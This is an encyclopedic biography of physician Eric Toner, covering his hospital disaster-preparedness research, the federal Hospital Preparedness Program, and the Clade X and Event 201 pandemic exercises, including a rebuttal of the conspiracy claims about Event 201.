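# Eric Toner: emergency physician and pandemic-preparedness researcher

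## From the emergency department to the Center for Biosecurity

Eric Toner is an American physician who studies how health systems can prepare for pandemics, bioterrorism and other disasters that produce far more patients than usual. He trained in internal medicine, worked for 23 years in an emergency department outside Baltimore, and in 2004 left practice for a research group that is now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (the Center). Hospital disaster planners know him for his studies of their work. Outside that field, he is known mainly for Event 201, a pandemic exercise about a fictional coronavirus that he designed and the Center ran in October 2019, shortly before COVID-19 appeared.

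The Center works on biosecurity, which means preventing, detecting and responding to dangerous disease outbreaks, especially those that people cause deliberately or by accident. Much of the field deals with laboratories, vaccines and treaties. Toner has mostly worked on the stage after prevention has failed, when patients are arriving at hospitals.

### Training and St. Joseph Medical Center

Toner grew up in Fairfax County, Virginia, and attended the University of Virginia for college and medical school. He described his career in *Eric Toner, MD ’78* (2022), an interview in Virginia Medicine, the school's magazine for medical alumni. Throughout college he worked at the university hospital, first as a volunteer and then in paid jobs, and some of that work was in the coronary care unit. When he graduated from medical school in 1978, he planned to become a cardiologist. But after rotating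 through the cardiology division during his residency at the Medical College of Virginia, he was sure that he did not want the specialty.

He had no second plan and still had a public health service scholarship to work off. When he moved to Baltimore, he took what he thought would be a one-year job in the emergency department of St. Joseph Medical Center in Towson, Maryland. He seems to have started in about 1981, and he stayed until 2004. He told the magazine that he never intended to go into emergency medicine, but *Swine flu Q&A with UPMC biosecurity expert*, an interview from the 2009 influenza outbreak, lists him as board certified in both internal medicine and emergency medicine.

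Toner also headed a large group practice of emergency physicians, and he co-founded and managed both a large primary care practice and an independent urgent care center, according to *Eric Toner, MD*, his undated staff profile at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. He became involved in hospital disaster planning in the mid-1980s, long before the field had much money or prestige, and eventually became medical director of disaster preparedness at St. Joseph.

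For most of those years, disaster planning was one of several administrative duties, and he did it through the hospital's disaster committee. The committee became a much greater responsibility after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It took still more of his time after SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), a coronavirus disease, spread internationally in 2003, often inside hospitals. The committee work grew into a half-time position on top of his clinical work. By 2004, he told Virginia Medicine, "something had to give", and he gave up seeing patients.

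### The Baltimore County coalition

The year before he left, Toner led the creation of a healthcare coalition in Baltimore County that brought together the people responsible for disaster preparedness at the county's five hospitals, its health department and its Office of Emergency Management. The Center, his employer, describes the coalition in its profile of him as one of the first in the country. This is plausible because the federal program behind it was then about a year old.

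That program is the Hospital Preparedness Program, which the US government set up in 2002, after the September 11 and anthrax attacks of 2001. It is still the main source of federal money for health care preparedness. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), which runs it, describes how it works in *Hospital Preparedness Program (HPP)*. ASPR gives money and guidance to 62 recipients: the states, the territories and freely associated states, the District of Columbia, and three large local jurisdictions (Chicago, New York City and Los Angeles County). Those governments pass funding and other support on to the coalitions in their areas.

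A healthcare coalition is a standing group of hospitals, health departments, emergency managers and other responders in one area that plans for and responds to disasters together. Between disasters, members hold joint exercises, look for gaps in readiness, train staff and agree on how to communicate. During a disaster, they share equipment, supplies and up-to-date information. Scientific American's *Trump Aims to Cut Program Used to Help Hospitals Evacuate during Disasters* lists some of what federal money has paid for: radio and other communications systems that link hospitals to emergency responders, supplies for chemical decontamination, and the salaries of regional coordinators who run trainings and respond to events.

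None of this happens by itself, because hospitals normally operate independently and often compete for the same patients. A hospital that floods or loses power needs to know within hours which of its rivals has empty beds and who can move the patients. *Hospital Preparedness Program / Health Care Readiness and Recovery (HCRR)* (2026) describes one case. The brief is by Trust for America's Health, an advocacy group that wants more money for the program. On April 19, 2023, 18 tornadoes hit central Oklahoma. The agency leading the local coalition worked with hospitals, ambulance services, public health officials and nursing homes to find out who needed help, and it helped arrange the immediate evacuation of 79 residents from a damaged nursing home. None of the residents was hurt. The case shows what coordination involves, but an advocacy group naturally picks its successes, and we can't tell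 from one case how the residents would have fared without a coalition.

Toner's coalition had only seven member organizations. ASPR now counts 282 coalitions with 47,836 members, an average of about 170 each. Depending on local needs, members can include nursing homes, mental health services and supply companies.

All this is meant to create surge capacity, a health system's ability to treat many more patients than usual. Surge capacity depends on staff, space and supplies, and a shortage of any one can make the other two useless. In his Virginia Medicine interview, Toner said that hospitals that run lean, with "just enough of everything", have no spare capacity when something bad happens. He pointed out that even a bad influenza season can severely strain such hospitals for weeks.

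A coalition can find and share its members' spare capacity. This works best when the disaster is local, as in Oklahoma, and neighboring hospitals are unaffected. In a pandemic those hospitals may be just as full, so each hospital needs its own spare capacity beforehand, and somebody has to pay for it while it stands idle. Toner is unusually forgiving of hospital executives who don't, perhaps because he had managed medical businesses himself. He asked the magazine's readers to imagine a chief executive with a million dollars to spend either on preparing for an event that may never come or on a parking garage that a new cancer unit needs. He said he would vote for the garage too. He called the choice "not irrational" but added that "eventually you lose the gamble." He wanted more federal and state money for preparedness, and he wanted hospitals to be more willing to spend their own.

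The federal part of that remedy is in doubt. The White House asked Congress to end the Hospital Preparedness Program's $240 million in funding for fiscal 2026, calling the program "wasteful and unfocused" and arguing that states could design and pay for their own. Congress kept the funding, but ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* again proposed eliminating the program. Trust for America's Health, by contrast, argues that earlier cuts reduced capacity and left wide differences in readiness from state to state, and that funding increases matter most in states with small public health budgets. If that is right, the states that would have to replace the most federal support are among those least able to do so.

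### The Center and its names

The group Toner joined has had four names and has changed parent institutions twice. D. A. Henderson, who had directed the World Health Organization's smallpox eradication program, founded it at Johns Hopkins University in 1998 as the Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Our History* describes it as the first nongovernmental organization to study how vulnerable American civilians were to biological weapons. In September 2003 its director, Tara O'Toole, and her deputy, Thomas Inglesby, announced that they and most of their colleagues were leaving to launch the Center for Biosecurity of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC) on November 1, according to CIDRAP News' *Johns Hopkins biodefense experts head in new direction* (2003). It became the UPMC Center for Health Security on April 30, 2013, according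 to a press release that SecurityInfoWatch published as *Center for Biosecurity of UPMC changes name* (2013). Its leaders wanted a name that also covered their newer work on natural disasters, foodborne outbreaks, and chemical and nuclear emergencies. In January 2017 it returned to Johns Hopkins, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *2017 Annual Report* (2017) describes the Bloomberg School of Public Health as its "new home".

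Toner joined the center during its UPMC years, a few months after its staff had left Johns Hopkins, and did not become part of Johns Hopkins until 2017. Short biographies that give only the center's current name leave this out. His early reports came from the Center for Biosecurity of UPMC, though the people and the city are largely the same. Baltimore Fishbowl, a local news site, described the 2017 move as a return to Baltimore, but the headquarters had already been there under UPMC.

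The reasons for the Center's 2003 move to UPMC help explain why a policy group had a role for a hospital physician. UPMC, which ran hospitals and health plans, had made an unsolicited offer that included an endowment. The Center's leaders wanted to test their ideas about training, patient care and public health in a working health system. They also thought that the Center, which then had four full-time faculty members and 16 administrative staff, had to at least double in size and form working relationships with hospitals and with state and local preparedness programs. Toner had just spent a year or more building that kind of relationship in Baltimore County. Whether or not this is why the Center hired him, he had practical experience that it had said it needed.

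### Posts and colleagues

His first title was senior associate. He held it at the time of the 2009 swine flu interview, and the UPMC Center for Health Security (2013) still listed him as a senior associate in its annual report for 2012–13. By January 2022, when he spoke to Virginia Medicine, he was a senior scholar at the Center and a senior scientist in the Department of Environmental Health and Engineering at the Bloomberg School. His profile on the Center's website gives the same two titles. As of November 2025, he was still on the Center's staff list (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Our People*).

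Toner is also an associate editor of *Health Security*, a peer-reviewed journal that the Center launched in 2003 as *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism*. In April 2024 the *Editorial Board* page of the journal's publisher, Mary Ann Liebert, listed 25 associate editors from the Center, including several of its junior analysts, with Inglesby as editor-in-chief. The role therefore seems to come with working there, and means less than it might elsewhere. Toner and his colleagues often publish in the journal, and when they do, its editors are people from their own office. His other editorial post, managing editor of the online newsletter *Clinicians' Biosecurity News*, was closer to his old profession. The Center appears to have stopped publishing the newsletter, though the profile still lists the job.

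Inglesby, a physician trained in infectious diseases, has been Toner's most constant senior colleague. He was the Center's deputy director at the time of the 2003 move and its director by 2013. He was on the team Toner led for Clade X, the Center's 2018 pandemic exercise. From 2020 to 2022 Inglesby also held federal posts, including White House coordinator for COVID-19 testing, according to WHO's *Dr Thomas V. Inglesby*.

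Two other colleagues, Crystal Watson and Tara Kirk Sell, worked with Toner mainly on the exercises. Watson, who studies risk assessment and crisis decision-making, joined the Center in 2004, the same year as Toner, and was on the Clade X team. She has also written about the Hospital Preparedness Program, another of Toner's interests, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Our Team*. Sell was a senior analyst at the Center by 2013 and later a senior scholar. According to a description published by BioMed Central, her research aims to improve public health policy so that disasters and terrorism do less harm to people's health.

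In 2017, Toner and 12 co-authors published a paper in *Health Security* that proposed a working definition of "global catastrophic biological risks" as biological events so sudden and widespread that governments and the private sector together could not control them. His co-authors included Inglesby, Watson, Sell and much of the rest of the Center's staff. With so many names on it, the paper, like some of the Center's other publications, is good evidence of what the Center thought but weak evidence of what Toner in particular thought. That same year, the Center received a $16 million grant from the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder with an interest in such risks.

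His papers with smaller groups are more informative. In a 2012 paper for the *Journal of Critical Care*, Toner, Amesh Adalja, Richard Waldhorn and Matthew Watson proposed specialized centers for severe lung injury to improve care in pandemics and in ordinary times. Adalja works on emerging infectious diseases and has served on government panels that wrote guidelines for treating plague, botulism and anthrax in mass-casualty settings, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Amesh Adalja, MD, FIDSA*. Waldhorn, a physician whom the Center listed as a contributing scholar, worked with Toner on the hospital studies, including an evaluation of the federal program that had supported the Baltimore County coalition.

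## Research on how hospitals prepare for disasters, 2004 to 2019

Much of Toner's early work at the Center dealt with pandemic influenza. In 2006 he and Waldhorn published recommendations on how hospitals should prepare for it, which they later adapted in *What US Hospitals Should Do Now to Prepare for a COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020). Also in 2006, Toner was the lead author of a report on a meeting of preparedness experts and hospital leaders at the Center. *Complacency could be deadly in pandemic*, a trade article from the time, reported that the participants concluded hospitals were ill-prepared for even a mild pandemic.

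Toner's advice began with staff, because without health care workers "everything else is moot." Many might stay home. In one survey of public health workers, 42% said they would not report for work in a flu pandemic. He wanted hospitals to stockpile several kinds of protective equipment and match the level of protection to each worker's contact with patients. He also wanted them to house flu patients together so that fewer staff would be exposed. The Center suggested signing up retired clinicians as volunteers in advance. Toner thought every hospital should plan with neighboring hospitals, even if the nearest one was miles away.

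This advice was based on estimates from a study he did in 2006, which Childs (2007) reported for ABC News in *Hospitals Unprepared for Pandemic Surge*. In a moderate pandemic, flu patients would occupy 19% of a hospital's ordinary beds, 46% of its intensive care beds and 20% of its ventilators. Toner said this was nearly all the surge capacity most hospitals had. In a pandemic like that of 1918, a hospital would need twice its ordinary beds, four times its intensive care beds and twice its ventilators for flu patients alone.

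Total demand may not rise this simply. The National Academies cite evidence from the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto that inpatient admissions can fall. One likely reason is that hospitals postpone other care, which costs them money.

### What a pandemic would cost a hospital

The Center estimated that an average hospital, with 164 beds, would have to spend $1 million to get ready for a 1918-like pandemic. That was $200,000 for a plan, $160,000 for training, $400,000 for a minimal stock of protective equipment and $240,000 for other basic supplies. Staying ready would cost another $200,000 a year. The American Hospital Association took the estimate to a Senate committee and put the national total at $5 billion, according to KFF Health News' *Flu Pandemic Preparations Would Cost U.S. Hospitals $5B, AHA Official Says*.

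In 2007 Jason Matheny, a researcher at the Center, worked with Toner and Waldhorn to estimate what hospitals would lose during a severe flu pandemic. They used planning assumptions from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that such a pandemic could infect 90 million Americans and put 9.9 million in the hospital. The country had about a million hospital beds. HHS had suggested that hospitals make room by postponing elective procedures, so the estimate included the cost of deferring those admissions and of treating uninsured patients who could not pay. They estimated a net loss of about $4 billion and found that some hospitals would risk insolvency, according to the Center for Biosecurity's *Pandemic Flu Would Have Severe Financial Consequences for Hospitals* (2007).

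Spread over a million beds, a $4 billion loss averages about $4,000 a bed, or roughly $656,000 for the 164-bed hospital. A hospital with many uninsured patients could lose much more. At the average, though, the hospital would spend more on preparing than it stood to lose, even if preparation prevented the entire loss. It would not, because masks and training do not recover the income from canceled operations such as hip replacements. The reason to prepare is to reduce deaths among patients and staff, a benefit that does not appear in a hospital's accounts.

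Later work raises some doubt about whether hospitals need a promise of compensation. Braithwaite and colleagues (2013), in *Microsimulation of Financial Impact of Demand Surge on Hospitals*, simulated the fall 2009 influenza wave and found no sign that the government had needed to offer hospitals extra money in advance. But that pandemic was mild, so the result is weak evidence about the severe pandemic that Matheny, Toner and Waldhorn considered.

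### The evaluation of the Hospital Preparedness Program

HHS then hired the Center to assess the first five years of the Hospital Preparedness Program, from 2002 to 2007, and to recommend what the program should do next. Toner led the project with Waldhorn. In May 2010 he described it to an online forum for emergency managers in a talk called *The Next Challenge in Health Care Preparedness*. The program had supported Toner's own coalition in Baltimore County, so he was not wholly detached in assessing it.

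The team first listed the elements of a prepared health system in a descriptive framework, delivered in December 2007. The framework drew on research since the 1980s, reports of real disasters and scenarios of worse ones. The team used it to guide interviews, and published the resulting evaluation in March 2009 as *Hospitals Rising to the Challenge*. In November 2009 it delivered a review of two pilot programs that awarded grants competitively, the Healthcare Facilities Partnership Program and the Emergency Care Partnership Program. A strategy for catastrophic events followed in December, with provisional criteria for measuring progress.

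For the 2009 evaluation, the team reviewed US literature from 1995 to 2007 and spoke with 133 people in 91 interviews, which usually lasted about an hour. The interviews covered every state and the major cities. Thirty-one of the interviews were with state health departments and 28 were with individual hospitals. In June 2008 a panel of experts reviewed the findings.

Toner and his colleagues concluded that individual hospitals had become significantly better prepared. They also found coalitions forming in every place they studied, though many were at an early stage. Planning for catastrophes had barely begun, including planning for crisis standards of care, the rules for treating patients when there are too few staff, beds or supplies for normal care.

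The interviews are better evidence of what had changed than of why. Many interviewees worked for health departments and hospitals that the program funded, and the team had no comparison group of hospitals outside the program. The changes could also be explained by the much stricter emergency standards that the Joint Commission, the private body that accredits most US hospitals, had issued in early 2001, before the program existed. In *Healthcare Preparedness*, Toner (2017) credits both the standards and federal programs with most of the progress since then.

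Toner also could not tell his audience whether the program, which had cost about $3 billion by 2010, had spent its money well. He said hospitals had "bought lots of stuff" in the early years, including some things they should not have bought. The grant rules may have encouraged this. According to the National Academies, federal funding improved equipment and supplies, but its restrictions discouraged spending on staffing, infrastructure and planning for alternative care sites. Toner nevertheless thought the program's budget, then about $350 million a year, was too small.

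### Why Toner favored coalitions

In the talk, Toner illustrated the case for coalitions with an anthrax scenario. A covert release exposes 330,000 people in a large city, and 13,000 develop inhalational anthrax, most of whom need critical care. Toner set the attack in Washington, where about 40 hospitals stood within 20 miles of the Capitol. If each could expand by 30% within a day, they would add about 3,000 beds, but only 400 would be for critical care. Finding 13,000 beds would take the surge capacity of every hospital from Philadelphia to Norfolk.

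No hospital can solve this problem by preparing harder on its own, and neither can a coalition that stops at the county line. Toner saw only three possible responses and thought a catastrophe would require all of them:

- **Bring help in.** The government had about 50 deployable medical teams and some mobile facilities, but they took days or weeks to arrive and could treat few critically ill patients.
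- **Move patients out.** Between 100,000 and 150,000 staffed hospital beds were empty across the country on an ordinary day. The difficulty was reaching them. Toner's slides, *The Next Challenge in Healthcare Preparedness* (2010), put the capacity of the military airlift at 3,300 patients in 54 hours, and far fewer if they were critically ill. Even at the full rate, moving 13,000 people would take almost nine days. He wanted planners to include buses and other private vehicles, which people use in large disasters anyway.
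- **Give less care than usual.** Toner argued that this can be better for the individual patient as well as for everyone else. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, surgeons performed complicated operations to save limbs where patients had no intensive care afterward. Some died who would probably have survived a simple amputation.

All of this requires rival hospitals to cooperate and distribute patients fairly. The final report therefore recommended that every hospital join a coalition and that neighboring coalitions build direct links.

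The team did not find a best design for a coalition. In some places, a committee of hospitals and other facilities advised the local government. More often, the health department connected the hospitals. Both arrangements seemed to work equally well, and the choice depended on local history, including, in Toner's words, "how much the hospitals hated each other." He advised HHS to specify what a coalition must be able to do, such as tracking patients and deciding how to allocate scarce supplies, and to let local people work out how.

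### Evidence that coalitions work

Toner's slides list disasters in which coalitions improved the response, including the Virginia Tech shooting and the Minnesota bridge collapse in 2007, Hurricanes Gustav and Ike in 2008, and a poisoning of race horses in Florida. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, Seattle, Los Angeles, New York City and other places opened medical coordination centers, which collected data from hospitals and planned the distribution of stockpiled antiviral drugs. These examples show that coalitions did useful work, but not how much difference they made, because the list includes no failures and no similar disasters in which hospitals responded without a coalition.

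The 2009 pandemic was also a weaker test of hospitals than it seemed. Three years earlier, Toner had doubted that American hospitals could handle a pandemic like the one in 1968. In *Swine flu Q&A with UPMC biosecurity expert*, given during the first wave in 2009, he compared the pandemic's mild illness to that of 1968 and said the hospitals he knew about had coped fairly well so far. He predicted that the virus would subside, return in the fall and cause a memorable flu season without a catastrophe. Toner and Waldhorn later put the death rate among patients at about 0.1% in 2009 and 0.5% in 1968, so the hospitals' performance in 2009 did not show that his earlier doubt was wrong.

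In 2009, Toner complained that every hospital was running drills, but it wasn't clear that hospitals were using the lessons to revise their plans. Officials who measured success by counting drills would miss this. *Majority of U.S. Hospitals Meet All-Hazards Preparedness Measures* (Infection Control Today, 2011) reported that more than 76% of participating hospitals met at least 90% of the program's measures in 2009. Yet when the HHS Office of Inspector General (2018) asked hospitals about the 2014 Ebola outbreak, most reported that they had not been prepared for it.

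Both results rest largely on what hospitals reported, and preparing for Ebola takes far more than a general disaster plan. Still, a hospital could evidently satisfy the program without being ready for a dangerous infection. It remains uncertain whether coalitions improve care nationwide, and finding out would require comparing patient outcomes in places with strong and weak coalitions.

### Ebola, Hurricane Sandy and the 2018 framework

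Toner also led a study of the US response to Ebola, which the Center and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published in June 2017. The CDC paid for the study, and three CDC staff were co-authors. The researchers interviewed more than 70 people from the CDC and from Atlanta, Dallas, New York and Omaha, the four cities that had handled confirmed cases. They turned the lessons into a checklist for hospitals, health departments, ambulance services and elected officials. Toner told the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2017) that a key finding was how many different people took part in the response, including many "who never expected to be involved."

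His group had found something similar after Hurricane Sandy struck New York and New Jersey in 2012. In *A Framework for Healthcare Disaster Resilience*, Toner, Schoch-Spana and colleagues (2018) write that most people who seek care after a large hurricane do so because they have lost their usual clinic, pharmacy or home nurse, not because the storm injured them. In one study of dialysis patients after Sandy, about a quarter missed at least one session, and 7.6% received dialysis in an emergency department. Even a well-prepared hospital can therefore fill up because a dialysis center across town has no power.

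The framework was the product of a two-year project, paid for by the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, that drew on 119 articles and 44 experts. It sorts disasters by what they demand of the health system:

| Kind of disaster | Examples | Who has to respond | US readiness in 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small mass injury or illness | Bus crash, tornado | Local coalition | Fairly good |
| Large natural disaster | Hurricanes Sandy and Maria | Coalitions, with outside and federal help | Weaker |
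| Complex mass casualty event | Las Vegas shooting, Ebola | Large specialty hospitals and coalitions | Weaker |
| Catastrophic health event | Severe pandemic, nuclear detonation | The whole country | Poor |

The readiness ratings are the researchers' judgments, informed by interviews and past disasters. They changed Toner's recommendations. He still wanted every hospital in a coalition, but he and his colleagues doubted that most community hospitals could ever become expert in burns, radiation injuries or Ebola, even with far more money. They proposed a national network of "disaster resource hospitals", mostly large academic centers, that would treat the hardest cases and train the other hospitals. They modeled it on the small group of hospitals that the government had designated for Ebola. In the Center's press release, Toner said that change should be "evolutionary, not revolutionary" (Alexopulos,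 2018).

Coalitions faced a new difficulty as hospitals merged into large networks covering several communities. A network has a business reason to keep its patients, so after a disaster it may prefer to send them to its own hospital in another town even if a competitor nearby has room.

### Panic, neglect and the parking garage

In his 2022 interview with Virginia Medicine, Toner gave two explanations for why hospitals underprepare. One was "panic-neglect cycles," in which a disaster happens, "everybody's hair gets set on fire," and hospitals then neglect preparation until the next one. The other was that people tend to believe terrible things happen to others. He said most hospitals, "including my own," had not taken his warnings about a pandemic seriously.

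Governments go through the cycle too. The Hospital Preparedness Program started at about $500 million a year, was still receiving about $350 million in 2010 by Toner's own account, and was down by about half in 2017. That decline was slower than he remembered when he told the magazine that preparedness funding was cut in half just a couple of years after 2002. The inspector general found that hospitals worried about the same pattern after Ebola. They reported being better prepared by 2017, but administrators doubted that they could sustain it.

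His other explanation is what he had called the "parking lot conundrum" in his 2017 commentary. Although disasters happen somewhere in the United States nearly every day, any particular hospital has only a small chance of facing one in the next five years, while a parking garage brings in revenue at once.

If executives are in denial, better information might change their minds. If they understand the odds and still prefer the garage, more warnings will achieve little, and someone has to pay them to prepare or require it. Judging by the figures for the 164-bed hospital, money seems to be the larger problem, since even an executive who was certain a pandemic was coming could not justify the spending on financial grounds alone.

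Toner answered the garage argument by saying that risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence, so a rare event can still be a large risk. He compared preparedness to insurance, a small regular payment against a severe loss. But unlike insurance, which pays the person who bought the policy, a hospital's preparation gives much of its benefit to patients, many of whom would otherwise have crowded into another hospital. That is a good reason for the public to pay for much of the preparation, and for regulators to require a minimum from every hospital so that those that prepare are not at a disadvantage.

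In 2016 the federal government began requiring providers in Medicare and Medicaid, the large public insurance programs, to prepare for disasters and coordinate with others. Toner welcomed the rule but noted that it came with no funding and little enforcement. About 30% of hospitals were losing money when the Center studied them in 2006, and hospitals that lose money have little to spend on new requirements.

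The grants Toner asked for would not have closed the gap either. In 2017 he called for raising the Hospital Preparedness Program's budget to $375 million a year. Divided among the country's roughly 5,000 hospitals, that is $75,000 each, well under half of the $200,000 a year that the Center had said an average hospital needs to stay ready for a severe pandemic. In 2018 Toner and colleagues suggested restoring the program's peak budget of $500 million, which comes to $100,000 per hospital. Coalitions can save money by buying and training together, but the savings would have to be large to make up the difference.

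In the 2018 framework, Toner and his colleagues suggested that Medicare and Medicaid pay disaster resource hospitals a modest extra amount for each admission. This proposal is better suited to the cycle of panic and neglect because the money would not depend on each year's federal budget. But only the large hospitals in the network would receive it, so the executive of a 164-bed hospital would still have good reason to spend money on the garage rather than on disaster preparation.

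## The pandemic exercises: Clade X, Event 201 and Catastrophic Contagion

Toner began designing exercises for cabinet secretaries, health ministers and heads of large companies, who can do much more about a severe pandemic than the executive of a single hospital can. He told Contagion, a medical news outlet, that the Center's exercises were "primarily educational tools." He wanted to show leaders that a severe pandemic could disrupt a country as much as a national security crisis.

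In a tabletop exercise, players say what they would decide as a fictional emergency unfolds, without deploying anything. *Implementation of Risk Communication Tabletop Exercise and Areas for Improvement*, a case study from South Korea's disease control agency, lists the parts that the World Health Organization (WHO) describes in its manual: an opening problem, updates that change the situation, and a debriefing. The Korean officials used their exercise to check their own procedures, while the Center wrote its exercises to educate senior leaders and the public. For that reason, the Center staged them with news broadcasts, staff briefings and a moderator who put decisions to the players.

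It had done this twice before, with fictional smallpox attacks in Dark Winter (2001) and Atlantic Storm (2005). Dark Winter took place before Toner joined. Lakoff writes in *Unprepared*, a book on global health emergencies, that Dark Winter's designers wanted to make senior national security experts more aware of biological weapons and prompt them to act.

### Clade X

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held Clade X in a Washington hotel ballroom on May 15, 2018, in front of nearly 150 guests and an online audience. Toner led the team and spent a year creating the exercise. Ten players acted as US government leaders at a series of National Security Council meetings. Several had held similar jobs. Julie Gerberding, a former director of the CDC, played the CDC director, and Tara O'Toole, who had once run the Center, played the secretary of homeland security.

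The Clade X scenario began with about 400 cases of a new disease, mostly in Frankfurt and Caracas. The players later learned that an extremist group had engineered the virus and released it to shrink the world's population. By the end of the day, 20 months had passed in the scenario and 150 million people had died, including at least 15 million Americans. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018) gives the same toll but says the deaths came within a year.

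In a Business Insider interview that ScienceAlert republished, Toner projected that the toll could reach 900 million if efforts to develop a vaccine kept failing. Some headlines gave that figure as the toll, but the exercise did not reach that point.

According to the New Yorker's eyewitness account, *The Terrifying Lessons of a Pandemic Simulation*, the health experts opposed a ban on travel from the affected countries because it would divert resources and disrupt supplies of protective equipment. Jim Talent, a former senator playing the secretary of defense, was willing to follow their advice but pointed out that voters would want a ban, and that somebody had to explain how it would make them less safe. The experts had not thought to put it that way. The players also rejected a plan to give scarce vaccine to essential workers, members of Congress and business leaders ahead of children and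 pregnant women.

Five months into the fictional crisis, Tom Daschle, a former Senate majority leader, complained, "I still can't tell you who's in charge." In real life, Rear Admiral Tim Ziemer would have been in charge, but he had lost his post at the National Security Council a few days before the exercise.

Toner drew the lesson that even experienced and dedicated officials would struggle, "because we don't have the systems we need." The Center closed the exercise with six goals for the United States:

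- Develop the ability to make vaccines and drugs for a new pathogen within months.
- Build a strong and lasting system of global health security.
- Build a national public health system that can manage a pandemic.
- Plan how to use all of the country's health care resources in a catastrophe.
- Adopt an international strategy for research that increases pandemic risks.
- Prepare the national security community to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks.

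The fourth goal was closest to Toner's hospital research. He told Business Insider that few people knew how close the health system had come to collapse in the 2009 influenza pandemic. His assessment during that pandemic's first wave had been less grim, and the fall wave that followed may explain the difference.

In the months after Clade X, the Center briefed congressional staff, the CDC and a Biological Weapons Convention audience on the exercise. In January 2019 a commission at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, played it again. The players included three members of Congress and two senior administration officials, according to CSIS's *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise* (2019). NTI's *Risky Business* reports that the Center also helped run a shortened version for congressional staff, with the aim of persuading them to continue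 supporting global health security.

### Toner on engineered pathogens

Toner called the Clade X scenario "quite plausible" and said researchers were convinced that somebody could create and release such a virus. He would not explain how the team had worked this out, saying, "We don't want to provide a recipe for how to do this." The team based its fictional group largely on Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and had reportedly tried to develop biological weapons first.

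Toner did not put a probability on an attack. He said of a deadly pandemic that "it will happen," but that includes natural outbreaks, and he thought the response to an attack would not necessarily be different. This is a useful argument for preparedness, since hospital beds and fast vaccines help whatever the source of the virus. It applies less well to prevention, because controls on risky research do not stop a virus from jumping to people from wild animals. A group that has released one virus may also release another, so police and intelligence agencies would have work to do after an attack that they would not have after a natural outbreak.

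### Event 201

On October 18, 2019, the Center ran Event 201 in New York with the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. Toner led the team, with Crystal Watson and Tara Kirk Sell as co-leads. The Open Philanthropy Project, which had funded Clade X, also funded this exercise.

Event 201 was about how governments would work with companies and international organizations, unlike Clade X, which had been about one government. Freethink's *The next pandemic is out there. Is the private sector ready?* describes the exercise's 15 players as members of a fictional "Pandemic Response Board." They included executives from Lufthansa, Marriott and Johnson & Johnson, the director of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention, and Avril Haines, a former US deputy national security adviser. The name Event 201 referred to the roughly 200 epidemics the world sees each year, one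 of which would eventually become a pandemic.

In the scenario, a new coronavirus passes from bats to pigs to people in Brazil. It spreads through crowded South American cities, and air travelers carry it to Portugal, the United States, China and then many other countries. After 18 months it has killed 65 million people. Over three and a half hours, the players discussed medical supplies, travel and trade, finance and communications. The Center had recorded the news broadcasts in advance, so the death toll reflected the designers' assumptions more than the players' decisions.

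The partners published seven recommendations in January 2020, while the real coronavirus was spreading from Wuhan, according to Medical Xpress (2020). The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Event 201* gives them in full. In short:

1. Governments, international organizations and businesses should plan now for how to use companies' logistics, distribution and communications in a pandemic.
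2. They should enlarge international stockpiles of vaccines and treatments.
3. Countries and transport companies should keep travel and trade going.
4. Governments should spend more on developing vaccines, treatments and tests, and on making them quickly in large quantities.
5. Business leaders should press for better preparedness.
6. International organizations should give priority to reducing economic damage.
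7. Governments and companies should find better ways to combat misinformation, and media companies should promote authoritative messages and suppress false ones.

COVID-19 soon cast doubt on whether the advice to keep borders open was right for every country. New Zealand closed its border to most travelers in March 2020 and was among the places that contained the virus. It was a special case, as an island that acted early, and many other countries' bans let the virus in, as the designers had expected.

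The advice on misinformation works only if the authorities are reliable and agree with one another. Scientific American's *Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Donald Trump* (2020) recounts that in March 2020 the CDC stopped giving press briefings, while the Trump administration reassured the public that the virus was less dangerous than health experts said. A media company that wanted to promote the authoritative message would have had to choose between the administration's and the health experts'.

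### The claim that the pandemic was planned

On January 24, 2020, the conspiracy website InfoWars ran a headline claiming that the Gates Foundation and others had predicted up to 65 million deaths from the coronavirus. The same day, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security replied in its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) that it had made no prediction. It said its inputs for the fictional virus were "not similar" to the new one and that it did not now expect 65 million deaths.

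Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became US health secretary in 2025, claimed that Event 201 showed officials already knew the pandemic had begun or was about to begin. The rapper Pitbull suggested that the exercise was a rehearsal for a planned pandemic, a claim PolitiFact rated false.

The evidence for these claims is the timing and the choice of virus, and both have ordinary explanations. Science Feedback's *Event 201 isn’t evidence that authorities knew or planned the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) points out that coronaviruses were an obvious choice because one had caused the 2003 SARS outbreak, which killed 774 people. In *New Coronavirus Wasn’t ‘Predicted’ In Simulation* (2020), David Hamer, an infectious disease specialist at Boston University, told FactCheck.org that respiratory viruses such as SARS suit these exercises because they spread easily.

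Governments and research groups ran dozens of pandemic exercises in the two decades before COVID-19, so at least one was likely to take place within a year of any real pandemic. The Center also streamed Event 201 live and posted the videos, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was rehearsing a secret plan.

### How COVID-19 differed from the exercise

Toner told Nautilus in *The Good and Bad News from a Coronavirus Pandemic Model* (2020) that the model behind the 65 million figure was "relatively crude" and meant only to "tee up some discussion." He was reasonably confident in its first few months, but its simplicity produced very large errors after that.

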